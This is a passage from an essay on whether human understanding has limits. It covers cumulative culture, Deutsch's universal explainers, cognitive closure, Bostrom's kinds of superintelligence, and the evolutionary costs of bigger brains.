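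Pinker's account also makes it harder to say which human abilities are accidental. He suggests that metaphorical abstraction evolved because it let people reason about more kinds of subject. If so, selection favoured applying old concepts to new problems, and the general ability behind algebra would be an adaptation even though algebra itself is a by-product.

### Explorers without local knowledge

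Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, doubt that individual reasoning can explain even hunting. They accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and understanding causes, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People learn how to do this through cumulative culture, knowledge that grows over generations beyond what one person could invent.

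Their main example is the Inuit of the central Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. An Inuit family needed layered caribou-skin clothing with waterproof seams, a snow house with a low entrance tunnel to keep in the heat, and a stone lamp that burned seal fat through a wick of moss. Hunters could make bows only from driftwood, horn and antler, which tend to break under strain, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of each bow to strengthen it.

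Intelligent European explorers sometimes died because they lacked this knowledge. Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries and where the main harbour's name means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had about two years to learn how to live there, but they failed and all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik for help, and they taught him to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive a dog sled. His party survived both winters and later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

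The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had only six. Scurvy, and perhaps lead from tinned food, also weakened Franklin's men and may have affected their judgement.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they stayed in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. The survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions, so they lost the experts' tools as well as their knowledge. For about forty years they had no kayaks, no bows and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few fish even though the streams were full of them. They remembered that these tools had existed but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the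 missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. The epidemic could have reduced the population in other ways, but a lack of intelligence or need does not easily explain why they had no kayaks.

### Why copying alone does not help

Pinker's account also includes culture, with clever individuals making discoveries and everyone else saving effort by learning from them. Boyd and colleagues argue that saving effort is not enough to make a population better adapted.

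Suppose knowing the right technique for present conditions is worth 10 units, and working it out takes effort equal to 4 units. A person who learns alone ends up with 6. The first imitators copy people who have worked the technique out and gain almost 10, so imitation spreads. But soon imitators are copying other imitators, and some of the techniques they copy suit conditions that no longer exist. Once copying produces the right technique only 60 per cent of the time, imitators also average 6. Imitation then stops spreading, and the population is no better off than before anyone imitated.

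Copying makes a population better off only if it also improves what there is to copy. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can start from a bow that earlier archers have improved and make one more small change. They can also copy whoever is most successful, and combine one archer's bow with another's way of tying the sinew. Someone who copies a good bow in every detail will copy its useful features along with some useless ones. People can do all of this without knowing why the bow is good.

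When the Inuit of West Greenland acquired guns, they found that their kayaks drifted off course before they could take aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, fastened a partly submerged board to his kayak's stern to imitate a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, perhaps because he was successful, but were so embarrassed by their clumsy versions that they hid them below the waterline. The boards worked there, and over the next fifty years other hunters refined them into a keel. Reimer used some reasoning to see that a kayak needed steadying, but nobody planned the step that made the device work.

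### An experiment with a wheel

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Boyd and their colleagues tested whether a device can improve without its makers understanding it better. They built a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could be set at any of twelve positions, for a total of 20,736 arrangements. The wheel rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Placing the weights near the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, while raising its centre of mass can give it a faster start. The best arrangement balances the two effects.

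Students in Lille, France, formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The wheels improved, but the students' predictions did not. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. The average number of correct predictions out of ten went from 4.60 to 4.47, which is a negligible difference.

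In another 14 chains, the students could also write a theory of the wheel for the next person. Their wheels improved no faster. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two principles. A student who received a theory about one principle understood that principle better than students without a theory, but understood the other one worse. A partial explanation seems to have narrowed what people tried.

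### The case for individual reasoning

Several researchers think reasoning played a larger part in the wheel experiment than its results suggest. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who studies cultural transmission, objects that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding. The students tended to avoid arrangements that made the wheel worse in both respects, so they were not choosing at random and had far fewer to search through. Derex's team accepts that intelligence plays some part, though Boyd still thinks the evidence favours culture.

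The prediction test may also have failed to measure what the students learned. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains of five. The wheels again became faster along the chains. This time the researchers also scored the written theories, which improved from the first person to the fourth and were better where the wheels were faster. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because the students practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. They also describe a study in Lyon in which people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better even when nobody passed anything on to them.

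These results weaken the claim that understanding did not improve, but they don't show that understanding made the wheels faster. People who inherit a faster wheel have a better example to explain, so better wheels could have led to the better theories. The theories also passed from person to person, so they could have improved by the same gradual process as the wheels.

People can make some simple objects without learning from a tradition. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked people to make baskets and found that even those who learned alone could plan a basket, build it and improve it over several attempts. They credit this to causal reasoning. However, a basket is much easier to work out than a kayak, and the first human tools were probably closer to baskets in difficulty.

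Reasoning matters most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without understanding it can succeed only while the situation stays the same. If the usual material runs out, they often need to know why the technique worked before they can adapt it. This matters for Wallace's puzzle because a problem nobody has met before has no successful solution to copy. The wheel, by contrast, had only two principles to discover and gave an exact score after every attempt. Bow makers get roughly that kind of feedback, but a mathematician with half a proof usually does not, so tinkering seems to explain bows much better than it explains algebra.

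### What would extend human reach

Doing algebra requires both a human brain and a culture that teaches it. People 50,000 years ago probably had brains much like those of people today, but none of them did algebra. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have lived in a culture that includes algebra, but none of them has learned it. Wright made part of this point in 1870, when he wrote that philosophers differ from foragers more in cultural than in biological inheritance.

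The accounts disagree more sharply about how the mind's reach could grow. If it depends mainly on the concepts a single mind can combine, good teaching and new analogies can extend it, but a subject that resembles nothing in human experience might remain out of reach for any mind built like ours. Understanding that subject would then require a different kind of brain, or a machine with different concepts. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees and claims that people can understand anything that can be explained.

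If reach depends mainly on culture, it can grow a great deal without changes in brains. More people make more discoveries, and better teaching and records preserve more of them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review of laboratory work, reports that knowledge is more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. Partial connection helps because separate groups can develop different solutions before exchanging them. Researchers dispute whether population size had the same effect in prehistory, since archaeologists have only rough estimates of how many people lived where.

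The size of a population also matters less if its members cannot use what others know. A person has only one lifetime to learn, so as knowledge grows people have to specialise, and some discoveries may depend on combining facts known to different specialists. Writing, libraries and computers ease that problem by storing knowledge outside anyone's head and making it easier to search. They also protect against losses like that of the Polar Inuit, who could not make kayaks for forty years after a single epidemic.

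## Whether there could be a kind of mind above the human kind

Nobody expects a chimpanzee to learn trigonometry, even with a patient teacher. Some subjects could be equally far beyond people, so that no school, library or computer would enable us to understand them. A mind that could understand those subjects would have a wider range than ours and so differ from it in kind, whereas a mind that only solved the same problems as people faster or better would differ in degree.

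David Deutsch thinks other minds could differ from human minds only in degree. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. According to *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, perhaps its most central claim is that nothing is beyond human understanding in the way trigonometry is beyond a chimpanzee's.

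### The jump to universality

Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some systems cross a threshold beyond which a few simple parts can do every job of a certain type. Deutsch calls this a jump to universality.
2. Computers made such a jump, and the human brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that another computer can.
3. The human ability to create explanations made a jump of its own, so people can explain anything that any mind can explain.
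4. If extra speed and memory could never make something intelligible to people, it would have no explanation at all, and to believe in such things is to believe in the supernatural.
5. Other minds can therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can use technology to catch up in both.

Number systems show what Deutsch means by a jump. The ancient Greek system could not express numbers above a certain size. Modern numerals can express any whole number with only ten digits, because a digit's value depends on its position. A 2011 review on the website Fourmilab gives another example, the alphabet, which can spell words that nobody has yet spoken, provided it has letters for their sounds. Deutsch thinks universal systems must be digital, meaning that they use a limited set of distinct elements. This lets a listener repeat a word correctly after hearing it in a strong accent,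 whereas small errors in a continuous signal would build up.

A universal computer needs few abilities. Suppose someone has several piles of pebbles and a list of instructions, and can do only three things: add a pebble to a pile, remove one, and check whether a pile is empty. To add 3 and 4, they remove a pebble from the pile of 3, add one to the pile of 4, and repeat until the first pile is empty and the second holds 7. To multiply 3 by 4, they remove a pebble from the pile of 3, add 4 to a new pile, and repeat until the pile of 3 is empty and the new pile holds 12. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that, with an unlimited supply of pebbles, lists of such instructions can carry out any computation a computer can.

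A universal computer can imitate another machine by following that machine's instructions one at a time. Deutsch applies this to brains in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that all thinking is computation, so human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He therefore rejects the fear that artificial minds could be as far above people as people are above insects.

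The charge of believing in the supernatural comes from Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, which the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack anything else, he wrote, Rees must be saying that the world is inexplicable. But Rees could have meant that the world is explicable to some minds but not to ours. Deutsch can rule that out only if people are universal explainers, which is what he set out to show.

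### Running a program and understanding it

Kelly points out that no real computer has unlimited memory, so none is fully universal. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers with the pebbles would take more pebbles than there are atoms in the observable universe, although a schoolchild could do it with pencil and paper in an afternoon or two. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. On this view, calling all people equally intelligent is like calling all computers equally capable because each could run the same programs with unlimited memory.

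Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit everyone, but replies that people can always add more of both, as they have done since they invented writing. This is a good reply about range, because every other mind in the universe is finite too. We cannot infer from our finite memory that another mind has a wider range than ours, although it could have a much higher level.

It is harder for him to show that someone who can run a program can also understand it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers make sense to Chinese readers, but he understands none of them. A person who worked through an alien's thoughts one symbol at a time might also reproduce the alien's conclusions without understanding them. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one reader makes the same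 point about his own childhood. In kindergarten, he could have learned to carry out every step of some advanced mathematics without knowing why he was doing it, and he could not have worked out a step again if he forgot it.

Deutsch thinks understanding takes more than universal computation. A chimpanzee's brain may be a universal computer too, and he guesses that it could hold a human mind if someone could rearrange it neuron by neuron. On his account, the chimpanzee lacks the right program. But if a better program could turn an ape into an explainer, another improvement might turn a person into something further, so Deutsch needs a reason to think that explanation is the last such jump. His reason is that people explain things by guessing at an answer and then criticising the guess, a general procedure that isn't tied to any particular subject.

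The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, replies that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek, and the infinitely many whole numbers don't include the square root of two. Deutsch's own examples of universality have limits of this kind, since ten digits can express every whole number but can't express a fraction without new notation. People could go on explaining things for ever and still miss whole areas of reality. Deutsch could point out that people did invent notation for fractions and for the square root of two, so a limit on one system of ideas need not be a limit on the people who use it. That shows that people can often escape such limits, but not that they can escape all of them.

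It also matters whether explaining is all or nothing. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, without having seen another cat do it. Patel thought this looked like a limited form of creativity, and that if limited creativity exists, people might have a limited form too. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain an extremely sophisticated program for moving through unfamiliar places, which would lead another cat to do the same thing. He added that no animal can tell a story. Deutsch may be right about cats, but his claim of a single jump is difficult to test because it is hard to tell a flexible inherited program from a small amount of creativity by watching an animal.

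### Why some people learn so much less than others

If everyone is a universal explainer, everyone should be able to understand quantum computing. Patel objected that between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. Many of them could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage that prevents such learning, but that damage could not explain a figure as high as 24 per cent. He attributed the rest to what people had learned and what they cared about. A friend of his says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a country whose language they had never wanted to learn, and they were soon speaking it. He thinks people who cannot read a driving licence are like someone from another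 culture who would have to learn a whole way of thinking before quantum computing made sense. The survey partly supports him, since about a quarter of the people at the lowest level were immigrants who may still have been learning English.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain if interest and culture account for most differences. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat children differently because of some unidentified feature, perhaps part of their appearance. Identical twins would share the feature, so adults in separate homes would treat them similarly, and the twins would end up with similar scores.

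That is possible, but it is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standard, which is that a good explanation is hard to vary because changing any detail would spoil it. An explanation in which an unknown feature provokes an unknown treatment could fit almost any result. The twin studies are small, and adoption agencies often chose similar homes, but genes probably affect how easily people learn.

Even so, people who differ in how easily they learn may not differ in what they could eventually learn. Someone who needs ten years to master a subject that takes others one year has the same range and a lower level. Nobody lives long enough to show what they could learn with unlimited time and interest, so school results can neither confirm nor refute Deutsch's claim.

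### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it grasp that property or understand that theory. The property may still be real. Electrons are real, for example, but monkeys are presumably closed to them.

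McGinn illustrates this with a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, because it has never seen one, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms. It might still notice that solids melt and wonder why. David Hume wrongly thought that human minds work like this. Even so, McGinn argues, our minds must work in some particular way, and nothing guarantees that this way can solve every problem.

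Chomsky gives a biological reason to expect limits. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. His best-known example is a rat in a maze where the correct route depends on prime numbers. To reach food, the rat might have to turn right at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, for instance, and left at all the others. It might memorise those turns, but no amount of training on them would teach it to turn right at 13, because it lacks the concept of a prime number. Chomsky expects that some questions are beyond people in the same way. He calls these questions mysteries, and he calls the ones people could solve but haven't yet problems. The distinction depends on the species, so a mystery for us might be easy for a mind with a different structure.

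Chomsky is surely right that a brain able to learn one thing easily will be worse at learning some others, but it doesn't follow that there are things it cannot learn at all. People cannot navigate as ants and bees do, but by his own account they can sometimes match them with instruments. Deutsch would add that the comparison with rats is misleading because rats don't explain anything. If explaining is a general ability, the difference between rats and people gives no reason to expect a similar difference between people and a higher kind of mind.

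Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, reached a view similar to Chomsky's from the idea that the mind contains specialised parts. He argued in 1983 that any mind with a definite structure would be better suited to some thoughts than others, and that there must be thoughts people are not equipped to think. McGinn also argues from the idea that the mind has separate parts, but the philosopher Diana Pérez considers his arguments inconclusive. Each part might be limited in what it can do alone, but people combine ideas from different subjects all the time.

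Thomas Nagel argued in The View from Nowhere (1986) that reality may extend beyond anything people can conceive. He imagined a world in which nobody's understanding ever developed beyond that of a nine-year-old. Relativity would still be true there, although nobody would understand it, and we could be in a similar position. In The Last Word (1997), Nagel also defended reason's power to reach truths that hold for every thinker. The two views are compatible because people could be right about everything they have proved and still be unable to reach other truths.

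### A true theory that nobody can grasp

McGinn's main example of a closed question is how the brain produces consciousness. People can study their experiences by introspection without learning how those experiences depend on the brain, and studying the brain reveals only cells and signals. He concludes that some natural property links the brain to consciousness and that we cannot form a concept of it. He also argues that a complete theory would have to let us understand what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, which we cannot do because we cannot form the concept of an experience so unlike our own.

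In reply, Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that "understanding" has two meanings. We can understand a subject by having a true theory of it, and we can understand a theory because it makes intuitive sense to us, even if it is false, like the ancient theory that the sun goes round the earth. McGinn wants to show that we could never have a true theory of consciousness, but they think his evidence shows only that such a theory would not make intuitive sense to us, and we might have the right theory despite that.

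The history of gravity fits this distinction. Galileo and Descartes thought the world worked like a machine, whose parts move by touching one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. According to Chomsky, physicists never made sense of it and lowered their aims from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. SelfAwarePatterns' *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) disagrees, arguing that Newton's contemporaries merely lacked the right concepts, since Einstein later explained gravity as a warping of space and time that spreads at the speed of light, with no action at a distance. But curved space-time is hardly easier to picture than a pull across empty space. Physicists found better theories of gravity, but the theories never became intuitive.

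### Whether we could recognise a closed question

If there are questions people cannot answer, it might be impossible to know which ones they are. A question that no one has answered in two thousand years might be beyond people, or it might need one more idea. McGinn accepts that a long record of failure is suggestive but far from conclusive. There might also be questions people cannot even ask, just as a rat in Chomsky's maze does not know that it lacks the concept of a prime number.

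Deutsch uses this difficulty to argue against the idea of closure. He told Patel that a claim that something is impossible needs an explanation, because without one people could call any unsolved problem impossible. Mathematicians have such explanations, including Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Even then, Deutsch argued, people can understand a great deal about what they cannot calculate. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write the function down and study its properties.

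This is a fair demand of anyone who says a particular question is closed to people. But Deutsch's claim that nothing is closed faces the same difficulty. A reader in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that people cannot check whether there is something they could not think of, because they could not think of it. The explanations people have found so far cannot settle the matter, since they include only those that people could find.

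There may be some indirect evidence for closure. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* considers whether a mind could discover its own limits, which would at least let people set some questions aside. Chomsky thinks psychologists could begin by finding out which concepts come naturally to people and which remain inconceivable however much they learn. This would show where people have difficulty, but the history of gravity suggests that they can often find true theories there too. The best evidence would be an artificial mind that made reliable discoveries in a field where people could follow none of its explanations, even after long, patient teaching.

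### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In Superintelligence (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind could greatly surpass people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of human thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as people are smarter than other animals.

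Deutsch accepts that the first two are possible, although he expects people to gain the same advantages. Quality is harder to fit into his view. If it means a wider range, his argument rules it out. But two minds with the same range, speed and memory can still differ enormously in how well they think, because one may use better methods. Suppose one method solves a problem with 100 parts in 100 × 100 steps, while another tries every combination, which takes 2^100 steps. At a billion steps per second, the first method takes a hundred-thousandth of a second and the second about 40 trillion years.

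Deutsch's own field provides a real example. Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, credits him with showing that quantum effects can make a computer more powerful than an ordinary one. Both kinds of computer can in theory carry out the same calculations, but for some tasks the best methods known for ordinary computers would take longer than anyone could wait.

Deutsch could answer that a better method is just knowledge, which people can learn. That is true of methods someone can write down, such as long multiplication. But much of what makes a good mathematician is a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and mathematicians cannot write most of that down. If that sense depends partly on how a brain is built, teaching will pass on only some of it. Despite Deutsch's argument, then, minds could still differ in quality. The difference would be one of degree, but it could be so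 large that in practice it would look like a difference of kind.

### A proof with too many parts

Suppose the crucial step of a proof depends on fifty conditions, and a mind can see why the step works only by considering all fifty together. People can keep only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once, and psychologists often put the number at about four.

People could probably still check the step. Whether an odd number of switches are on in a row of fifty depends on every switch, so someone who has looked at only forty-nine can't tell. But a person can find the answer by walking along the row and remembering only "odd" or "even", switching between them at each switch that is on. Mathematicians can likewise break any formal proof into tiny steps, each of which applies one rule to a few earlier lines, and check these on paper. They would then know that the theorem was true and could use it,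 but they might never see why it was true. Vlerick and Boudry describe this situation, in which people have a true theory but cannot grasp it.

People often get round such limits by inventing concepts. Mathematicians, for example, use the word "group" for a set, an operation and several rules, which lets them think about all of these as one thing. A person could grasp the proof if its fifty conditions could be combined into four such concepts, but that might not be possible. Whatever code someone uses, fewer than one in a thousand strings of fifty binary digits can have a name at least eleven digits shorter, because there are too few short names. Deutsch could say that a random string has no explanation to grasp, but a genuine explanation might still have more than four parts after being simplified as far as possible.

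Finding the proof would be even harder for people. There are 230,300 ways to choose four conditions out of fifty, and someone who looked at all of them might see no sign of a pattern that involves all fifty conditions. A mind that could hold fifty items at once might notice it immediately.

Deutsch would call this a shortage of memory that technology can fix. The extra memory would have to be inside the brain, or so closely connected to it that the added items were as easy to think about as the first four. A notebook would not be enough, because its owner can still think about only a few entries at once. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily. Deutsch told him that an artificial device could do the job of any part of the brain if it sent the right signals, and nothing known in physics rules that out. But someone with such an implant might be unable to explain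 the proof to anyone without one. That person would be above the present human level by Deutsch's account as well as Bostrom's, even if the range of human understanding had never changed.

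## Why natural selection did not make us smarter

After millions of years of natural selection, people can hold only about four items in working memory. This is puzzling if a larger working memory would let them grasp proofs that nobody can grasp now. Human memory may be near its design ceiling. Or it may be at a selection optimum far below that ceiling, because people with better memories would have had fewer children. That optimum would move if conditions changed.

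### What a large brain costs

According to *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), the brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's body mass and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. For someone who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, that is about 300 kilocalories. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain a tenth larger would need another 30, which is less than half a banana. Most people today would not notice the difference, but a forager would have had to find the extra food every day, even in weeks when there was hardly any. Thinking less would not have helped much, because a brain uses almost as much energy at rest as during hard thought.

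The brain uses a larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 60 per cent of a newborn's energy. In 2014, the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and his colleagues combined brain scans with growth records and found that the share peaks at around age five, at about two-thirds of the energy a child uses at rest. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the same age, which suggests that brain development delays the growth of the rest of the body. Children in foraging societies typically eat more than they bring home until their late teens, so parents have to feed several dependent children at once, and some children die before they are old enough to reproduce.

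Birth is dangerous too, because a baby's head barely fits through the mother's pelvis. The usual explanation is that a wider pelvis would make walking and running less efficient, but Anna Warrener and her colleagues found in 2015 that people with wider hips used no more energy to walk or run. Other researchers think the mother's metabolism limits the baby's size, because she cannot supply a larger fetus with enough energy. On either account, larger brains at birth would have led to more deaths.

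A complex brain is also vulnerable to harmful mutations, because most human genes are active in it and damage to many of them can impair it. Selection removes such mutations slowly. Suppose that in each generation a harmful version of a gene arises in one copy in 100,000, and that each carrier has 1 per cent fewer children. Selection removes harmful versions as fast as mutation adds them once they make up one in a thousand copies of the gene (0.00001 ÷ 0.01). If thinking depends on a thousand such genes, the average person, who has two copies of each, carries about two harmful versions. If a more elaborate brain depended on two thousand, the average person would carry about four. The typical brain therefore works less well than it would without these mutations.

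These drawbacks can stop a trait from growing long before the body reaches its limit. Suppose five successive increases in brain size would give a woman 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 extra surviving children, but each would also reduce the number by 0.15 through hunger, difficult births and slow growth. Selection would favour only the first three, which each add more than 0.15, although her body could produce a fourth. If food became easier to get and the loss from each increase fell to 0.075, selection would favour the fourth too.

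The benefits of a larger brain seem modest in people today, though nobody knows the exact figures. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 in a larger analysis in 2015. At that value, someone whose brain was 10% larger than average would score about 3 or 4 IQ points higher, and part of that difference could come from factors that affect both brain size and IQ, such as childhood nutrition.

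### Too much focus

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that thinking involves trade-offs even when food and childbirth impose no limits. They were responding to enthusiasm for drugs such as amphetamines, Ritalin and modafinil, which people take to concentrate or stay awake. They reasoned that if more attention, memory or willpower were always better, as advocates of these drugs often assume, and small chemical changes could provide it, selection should already have made those changes.

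Their account of trade-offs within a single task starts with the need to switch between goals. Someone picking berries must decide when to move to the next bush, as someone solving a problem must decide when to give up on an approach. Both waste time if they switch too soon or stay with a bush or an approach that is nearly exhausted.

In their example, a person who attends to one goal for t seconds gains

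F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t)

which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Switching to another goal takes 5 seconds, during which the person gains nothing. The average gain per second is therefore F(t) ÷ (t + 5). Someone who switches after 1 second gains 0.45 every 6 seconds, or 0.075 per second. Someone who stays for 10 seconds gains almost the full 1, but only once every 15 seconds, or 0.067 per second. The best choice is to stay for about 2.9 seconds, which yields about 0.104 per second. At that moment, another second on the same goal would bring in less than the average, so it is time to move on.

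A drug that made people persist longer would then help some and harm others. If it made people stay 2 seconds longer, someone who usually switched after 1 second would rise from 0.075 to 0.104, while someone who usually switched after 3 seconds would fall from 0.104 to 0.095.

Hills and Hertwig cite an experiment in which modafinil improved the performance of volunteers with lower IQs but not of those with higher ones, and another in which amphetamines helped people who did badly on a word-association task and hindered those who did well. Both studies were small, and chance can produce a similar pattern. People who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time, whether or not they have taken a drug.

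The example shows that persistence has an optimum, but this doesn't limit intelligence as a whole. A mind that did everything twice as fast, including switching, would face the same trade-off, but it would do best by staying for about 1.5 seconds and would gain 0.209 per second, exactly twice as much.

### Gains in one ability, losses in another

Hills and Hertwig also describe trade-offs between abilities. Suppose two abilities share 10 units of brain tissue, and performance at each is the square root of the units it gets. An equal split gives each a performance of 2.24. Moving 3 units from the second ability to the first raises the first to 2.83, a gain of 0.59, but lowers the second to 1.41, a loss of 0.82. If both abilities matter equally for reproduction, selection will keep the split equal. Hills and Hertwig argue that any trait at a stable optimum must have this asymmetry, so increasing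 it further should bring more loss than gain.

They support this with several human cases. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, who could remember almost anything but had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. Savants have exceptional skills in one area and serious difficulties in others. People with a large working memory do better on many tests but more often fail to hear their own name in a noisy room. In each case, a particular strength can accompany a weakness. But Shereshevskii and savants are unusual, and failing to hear one's name might be a sign of good concentration.

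Hills and Hertwig also use a much more contentious example, which adds little to their case. In 2006, Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending proposed that selection had raised the intelligence of Ashkenazi Jews over many centuries, and that inherited disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease were a side effect. Hills and Hertwig present this as supported by recent evidence, but Ashkenazi Jews descend largely from a small medieval population, in which rare disease genes could have become common by chance. Researchers have not shown that carriers of these genes score higher on tests, and differences between groups in average scores can also reflect schooling and culture.

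The positive correlations behind *g* don't rule out trade-offs between mental abilities, but they do suggest that many people could improve at several things at once before running into any. If abilities competed for brain tissue, one might expect people who did well on one mental task to do worse on others. But differences in overall resources can hide this effect. People who buy large houses also tend to buy expensive cars, even though money spent on a house cannot go on a car, because some people have more money. Some people may likewise have healthier brains or fewer harmful mutations, and so do better at everything.

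Another objection is that average IQ scores rose during the twentieth century. According to Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*, Hills answered that the gains were mostly in the lower half of the population and that the cleverest people did not seem to be improving. But Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz reported in 2011 that scores had also risen among the top 5 per cent of young Americans on several tests, mainly in mathematics.

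The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* compares limits on intelligence with limits on height. Being eight feet tall might be nice, but most human hearts could not pump blood that high. Giraffes are more than twice that height, but their hearts pump blood at roughly twice human pressure. The comparison supports a limit for bodies like ours, but leaves open the possibility that a different kind of body could have a higher limit.

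### Breeding cleverer animals

Biologists can test for such drawbacks by breeding animals selectively. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger and smaller brains, starting with three groups of 75 pairs. Weighing a brain required killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and compared them with their body length. In each group, they started one line from the young of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length and another from the young of those with the smallest.

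After two generations, the lines differed in brain size relative to body size by 9.0 per cent in females and 7.7 per cent in males. The larger-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. Larger-brained females also did better on a learning test. The researchers placed a card with two symbols at one end of the tank and a card with four at the other, and put food beside only one card. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded which end each fish swam to first.

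Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this test measured learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to connect the symbols with food, or that large-brained fish might have been hungrier. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food and had all eaten. In a separate test, large- and small-brained females were about equally willing to eat an unfamiliar pellet.

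Later tests gave a mixed picture:

- Larger-brained males did better in a maze that led to females, as *A larger brain confers a benefit* reports.
- *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a 2020 test of 96 females from the seventh generation, in which the fish had to adjust as the rewarded choice kept changing. Brain size did not predict how they learned.
- According to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, larger-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and their smaller guts did not digest food more efficiently to make up for it.
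- Larger-brained females survived better among predators, but males did not, as *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found.
- *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that larger-brained males had stronger sexual traits, where a simple trade-off would predict weaker ones.

The guppies also show that a selection optimum can be below a design ceiling, because wild guppies had not evolved brains as large as their bodies could support. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that by the fourth generation the difference between the lines had grown to 13.8 per cent in a sample of males. Part of that gap could come from the lines with shrinking brains, so these figures do not show how much the others grew. Still, brain size kept responding to selection, with no sign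 of a limit.

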